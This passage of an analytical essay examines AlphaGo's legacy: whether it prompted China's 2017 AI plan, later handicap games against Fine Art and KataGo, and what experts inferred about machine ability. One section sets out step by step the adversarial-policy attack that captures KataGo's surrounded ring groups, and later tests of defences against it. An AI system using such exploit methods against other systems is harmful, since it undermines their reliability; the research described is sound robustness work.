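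The content of the plan also predates Wuzhen. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, drew on work at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the state's advisory body for engineers, to propose five directions for research:

- turning big data into usable knowledge
- crowd intelligence, which combines the efforts of many people and machines online
- cross-media intelligence, which combines text, images, sound and video
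- hybrid systems of humans and machines
- autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles

The same five appear in the July 2017 plan under nearly the same names, so the technical core of the plan had been published months before Ke's match.

Pan mentions AlphaGo twice, once in a survey of recent excitement about AI, after Google's purchase of a neural network company and IBM's use of Watson in hospitals, and once as an example of learning from large amounts of data. Pan mainly argues that AI advances when it suits its surroundings, which had changed with mobile phones, sensors and the spread of the internet. Chinese cities, factories and hospitals also needed AI. Pan considers such conditions a stronger force than research breakthroughs, so AlphaGo is a small part of the argument.

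The reasons given in a scientific paper may not be the ones that persuaded politicians. Scientists who had wanted a national AI programme for years may have found politicians much more willing to listen once AlphaGo was famous, which would fit what the two professors told the Times. If so, the Lee Sedol match sped up a programme whose content came from elsewhere. Ke's defeat could have affected little more than how confidently officials presented the plan or how the public received it.

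Twelve days after the plan's release, Rogier Creemers and other specialists published an analysis of it that never mentions AlphaGo. Creemers presents the plan as a product of China's long tradition of central planning. He contrasts it with the American moon landing, which had one clear objective, while the plan reads to him like a long wish list. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster point to the science ministry, which was losing influence and could stay relevant by linking its other programmes to AI. Kania wrote the third part, and she too left out AlphaGo, although her other work gives it more weight than most.

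### What the numbers can show

Ding found that Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped after the Lee Sedol match, and by a similar amount after the American reports of late 2016. Kania says those reports got more attention in China than in the United States. Chinese readers took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major AI strategy. The search data support the idea that the Lee Sedol match caught the public's attention, but they also make the American reports a second plausible trigger for the July 2017 plan.

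Businesses had also reacted before Wuzhen, and an AI boom was already under way. Caixin Global reported in April 2017 that two of China's three biggest internet companies had recently announced AI laboratories, and that Tencent had entered a Go program called Fine Art in a tournament in Japan the month before. As many as 120 students were turning up for a machine-learning course with 60 places at Tsinghua University, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future*. Minlie Huang, who taught there, expected the Wuzhen summit to start "a new round of thinking and discussion" about AI.

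Investment figures are harder to use. Kai-Fu Lee writes that China received 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, passing the United States for the first time, and presents this as a response to the government's call. But the year was more than half over when the plan appeared. The Boston Global Forum article cites ABI Research, a market research firm, which counted nearly $5 billion for Chinese AI start-ups that year and $4.4 billion for American ones. The Chinese total came from only 19 deals, averaging about $260 million, and the American total from 155, averaging about $28 million. With so few Chinese deals, two or three large ones could decide which country came first. Newsweek reports that private investors put $4.5 billion into Chinese AI over the five years to 2017, less than ABI's figure for 2017 alone. The totals evidently depend on what each source counts as AI.

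Even a reliable total would not isolate AlphaGo's effect, because AI in general was attracting heavy investment. Pan cites figures showing that AI investment was higher in the first half of 2016 than in all of 2015. A better test would compare monthly funding for AI with funding for other technologies, in China and elsewhere, before and after March 2016. Public spending is also hard to trace. Allen estimates it at tens of billions of dollars but notes that the government does not disclose the total.

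The Sputnik story also survived because it was useful. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang to argue that international investors and the Chinese state have come to talk about AI in similar ways. A story of national shock followed by national effort suits both because it makes investment look urgent and state planning look decisive. It suited American writers too. Clark, for example, followed the news of the plan with a complaint that the United States was cutting its own science budget.

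In January 2025 it was the Americans' turn to be shocked, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that the American investor Marc Andreessen called a "Sputnik moment" (Engelsberg Ideas, *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*). American Affairs considers DeepSeek's technical advances overstated and attributes the shock to American complacency, because many observers had believed, despite the available evidence, that China could not make AI breakthroughs on its own. That June the World Economic Forum (2025) judged that DeepSeek's models performed as well as their American counterparts. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American systems.

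## 2018 to 2026: what later games show about judging machines

DeepMind retired AlphaGo without testing how many handicap stones a top professional would need against it, so evidence of the size of the gap comes from other programs. On 17 January 2018, less than eight months after Wuzhen, Ke Jie started with two stones against Fine Art, Tencent's program, on the FoxGo server and lost in 77 moves. According to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*, Ke admitted that the program was as strong as he was even after giving him that handicap. After an upgrade on 10 January, Fine Art had played 34 games against professionals, all at two stones, and won 30. That record is better evidence than Ke's single game, and it shows that two stones were too few for most of the professionals.

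However, two stones is a smaller head start than it sounds. Black places both stones and then White moves, so Black has only one move more than in an ordinary game. White usually also gives up the points it gets for moving second, but Fine Art may have kept them. One poster in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018), a forum thread about another Chinese professional's win that November, thought White still received 7.5 points. If the same was true in the January games, Ke had much less help than "two stones" suggests.

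### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean now ranked first in the world, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, a leading open-source program. He received a two-stone handicap in each game. He had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. It ran on four graphics cards of a type first sold in 2020.

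Few people expected Shin to win the match. He said he had never won a practice game against AI at two stones, only at three, as the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reported on the day of game one. People in the Go world thought even one win would be a success, according to Korean reports relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had an overwhelming record in earlier two-stone games against professionals. Its developer thought in 2020 that it was probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, and its training had continued since.

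Game one, on 17 July, went as expected. KataGo's unusual opening disrupted Shin's preparation so badly that he said he had wanted to ask for a restart. He avoided fights, but his lead shrank. A slightly wrong push at move 90 forced him to try to kill a white group in the centre, and he resigned when he failed. The rules allowed a player to resign only when at least 30 points behind or after losing a large group, so this was a heavy defeat.

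On 19 July Shin won by 4.5 points in about four hours and 50 minutes. According to Yangcheng Evening News, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he planned a long corner sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Midway through the game, he still thought he was going to lose. Cheon (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that it was the first official win by a professional against KataGo, even with a two-stone handicap.

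Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points in 221 moves. KataGo changed its opening, but the middle game had no large fight, and Shin turned an attack at move 80 into territory. Afterwards he said he had not beaten AI but was now sure he had narrowed the gap, a remark Kim (2026) quoted in the headline *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*.

The result is informative even though it comes from only three games. A player with the 12% success rate of Fine Art's opponents would win at least two games out of three only about 4% of the time. With a 30% chance per game, that rises to 22%. The people who expected Shin to lose therefore probably put his chances too low, but not necessarily by much.

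### How a hopeless player can be two stones behind

By DeepMind's ratings, Ke had about one chance in a thousand of winning an even game against AlphaGo Master. Nine years later, the best human could beat a program probably stronger than Master with a handicap of only two stones. Both measures can be right, because the ratings estimate the chance of winning an even game, while the handicap measures how much of a head start the human needs to win.

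Guancha reports that Shin began game three with a lead of 18.5 points. Suppose that a human loses 16 points on average to a program over a whole game, and that the loss varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. (Both figures are invented for illustration.) If the losses follow a bell curve, the human's chance of winning is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{h-16}{5}\right)$$

where *h* is the head start in points and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With no head start, this gives a chance of about one in 1,450. With 18.5 points it gives 69%. A program that loses few points and rarely blunders can make an even game hopeless for an opponent who is only a modest number of points worse.

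Shin's results roughly fit this pattern. If he also led by 18.5 points at the start of game two, he lost 14 points of his lead in that game and 7 in game three. Some of that loss was probably deliberate, since a human who is ahead also trades points for safety.

At the start of game three, the program estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99%. This did not contradict his practice record, because the estimate is for a game in which both sides go on to play like the program. Ke's win in the final of a Chinese tournament on 30 July was an even clearer example, as it came after the live estimate had put his opponent's chance of winning at 98.8%.

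KataGo was also better suited to handicap games than AlphaGo. A program that chooses moves only by its probability of winning can barely distinguish between them when nearly every move looks lost. KataGo also estimates the margin in points, so it can favor moves that reduce a deficit even when its chance of winning barely changes. This makes Shin's wins more impressive than similar wins against AlphaGo would have been.

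We still cannot infer from the match how many stones Ke would have needed in 2017, because Shin had learned from programs for years, reportedly spending more than ten hours a day with them, and the long time limit helped him. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to measure how strongly the unsettled parts of a position depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Professionals have played more entangled positions since 2016 than before, although the rise began around 2008. Their error rate in balanced positions still climbs through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low. Shin's quiet strategy therefore made sense, since he started with a lead and only needed to avoid having many complicated fights.

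### The blind spot in KataGo

Four years before Shin's match, researchers had found a way to beat KataGo without a handicap and without playing good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022, revised in 2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described how they trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Its strategy was adversarial, meaning it was designed to exploit a specific weakness in its opponent. An early version won through a technicality in the scoring rules, and many Go players dismissed those wins. The later version won by capturing stones.

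To capture a group, a player must fill all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group where KataGo is likely to surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, with moves elsewhere on the board in between.
4. KataGo's network keeps rating the ring as safe, so the program answers the other moves and doesn't rescue it.
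5. The attacker fills the last liberties and captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

A beginner can often see the danger once the ring is nearly surrounded, but KataGo's estimate changes only when it is too late. Nobody has established exactly why, but one suggestion is that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and counts some liberties twice when the stones form a loop. Search helps less than one might expect because the same network selects the moves to examine and evaluates the resulting positions.

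The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was running at settings strong enough to beat any human. The attacker was poor at ordinary Go, and amateurs could beat its early version even though KataGo could not.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, then learned the method from the program's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account on an online server. In February 2023, the Financial Times reported that he had won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving KataGo nine stones, a head start that should let a competent human beat anyone.

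KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one. Some of these defences stopped the old attack, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat it, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Against the version trained on the added examples, the new attacker still won 91% of games.

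KataGo has continued training since then, so that figure may not apply to the program Shin faced. Published accounts of his wins describe him winning through territory and careful endgame play, and show no sign of this attack. His match therefore shows roughly how strong KataGo is against an excellent player playing normally, while Pelrine's games show how badly it can fail against someone who knows its weakness.

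### Ke Jie's claim about AlphaGo

After game two in Wuzhen, Ke had called AlphaGo "100 percent perfection", according to the American Go Association. He apparently disliked training with AI for some time, but Yangcheng Evening News, citing people in the Go world, reported in July 2026 that he had overcome his dislike and now used several programs.

In August 2026 Ke Jie said in a livestream that people had found the weakness of the strongest programs and that the way to win was to "play dumb". He said researchers had used a very weak AI to beat a strong one, and that humans could copy its chaotic moves and win even after giving nine stones. He said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this when he played it. These remarks come from a post by the technology account Sanyan Caijing, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which quotes some and paraphrases others, so the general claim matters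 more than the exact wording. The method he described is recognisably the one Pelrine used.

Nobody can test the claim, because AlphaGo no longer plays and DeepMind never released it. The attack that beat KataGo also worked on two other open-source programs without further training, though in only a small share of games, so AlphaGo may well have had a related weakness. But AlphaGo Master had a different training history, and an attacker might have needed many games against it to find the right variation of the attack. Ke had three games and no attacking program to learn from. It is reasonable to say that he might have won, but much too strong to say that he certainly would have.

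The blind spot makes his March 2016 remark about loopholes seem more reasonable, since every AlphaGo version he knew about probably had some. But he was wrong to think he could find and use one during a game.

### What writers have inferred from AlphaGo

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, quotes Ke's January 2017 remark about the truth of Go in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. Ord's point is that the best players thought they were close to perfection until a machine showed how much better than humans it was possible to play. The handicap games support this, since humans had no hope of winning without a handicap. But Shin needed only two stones to compete, so centuries of human study had not been "completely wrong", as Ke put it.

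Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that major technologies often seem decades away to experts shortly before they arrive. His main examples are Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 thought powered flight was 50 years off, and Enrico Fermi, who doubted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible until a few years before he built one. Ke is a poor example, though people sometimes cite him as one, because he said in March 2016 that AI might beat every human within months. The players who, before 2016, expected to wait another ten years are much better examples.

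In her work on Go for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace instead studies how long machines take to pass from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. This requires a history of programs, and her work contains little about anyone's forecasts.

Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, is more sceptical about how far AlphaGo generalises in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026). She points out that Go has exactly known rules and a single reward at the end, win or lose, so a program can plan ahead reliably and play millions of games against itself. When DeepMind applied similar methods elsewhere, the gains were smaller, at about 4% in video compression and in memory allocation on chips, and between 5% and 30% in several more specialised projects.

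### Does the case support a general lesson?

The usual lesson is that people who excel at a task should not trust their sense that a machine can't match them. One objection is that Ke was an expert in Go with no particular skill at forecasting technology, so his error is weak evidence about people who have that skill. But AI researchers made similar errors in 2016, including two who favoured Lee Sedol by at least 4–1. General knowledge of the field was not enough without knowledge of what DeepMind had recently done. And people often ask those who do a job whether a machine could do it, so these experts' errors matter even if forecasting is a separate skill.

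A machine's current level is easy to judge only when the test resembles the situation that matters. In principle, the level is easier to judge than the rate of improvement, since anyone can measure it by playing enough games. But Ke judged the rate better than the level, probably because he had only a handful of games to judge the level from. In 2026 Shin could practise against a strong program as much as he liked, and his practice results were still a poor guide to the match. If his practice games were faster than the match, as practice games often are, that may explain much of the difference.

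Ke's case is also subject to selection bias. People remember his boast because he lost, and they would have forgotten a correct forecast that a machine would fail. Yudkowsky's examples have the same weakness. Errors in the opposite direction are easy to find. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Still, a single case is enough to show that a confident, well-informed expert can be badly wrong. It doesn't show how often this happens, which would take a large set of forecasts recorded before anyone knew the results, including the dull ones that turned out to be right.

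Dean's observation about rules and scores is a more serious objection to applying the case to most work. A company cannot replay a negotiation a million times and learn from a clear win or loss. One reply is that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned games without being given their rules, as Dean herself notes. Another is that the modest gains she lists reflect only what AlphaGo's method achieved elsewhere, while much of the recent progress in AI has come from language models built in other ways. Both replies show that AI can advance beyond Go-like tasks, but they don't make Ke's experience a good guide to how soon it will do so in any particular job.

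Experts can also err by thinking a machine flawless. Ke did so in 2017, as did other experts, since nobody then knew how to beat a top program reliably. The blind spot hardly matters against opponents playing normally, who still lose, but it does matter when someone has a reason to look for weaknesses. Although it took a specially trained program to find the blind spot, Pelrine needed no computer to exploit it once he knew the method.

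Too much respect also affects how people play. Yangcheng Evening News observed during Shin's match that when a program starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group alone, its human opponent tends to assume that it has already worked out the answer. That assumption is usually right, but KataGo also leaves the ring alone in Pelrine's games, and a player who trusted its judgment there would miss the chance to capture the ring.
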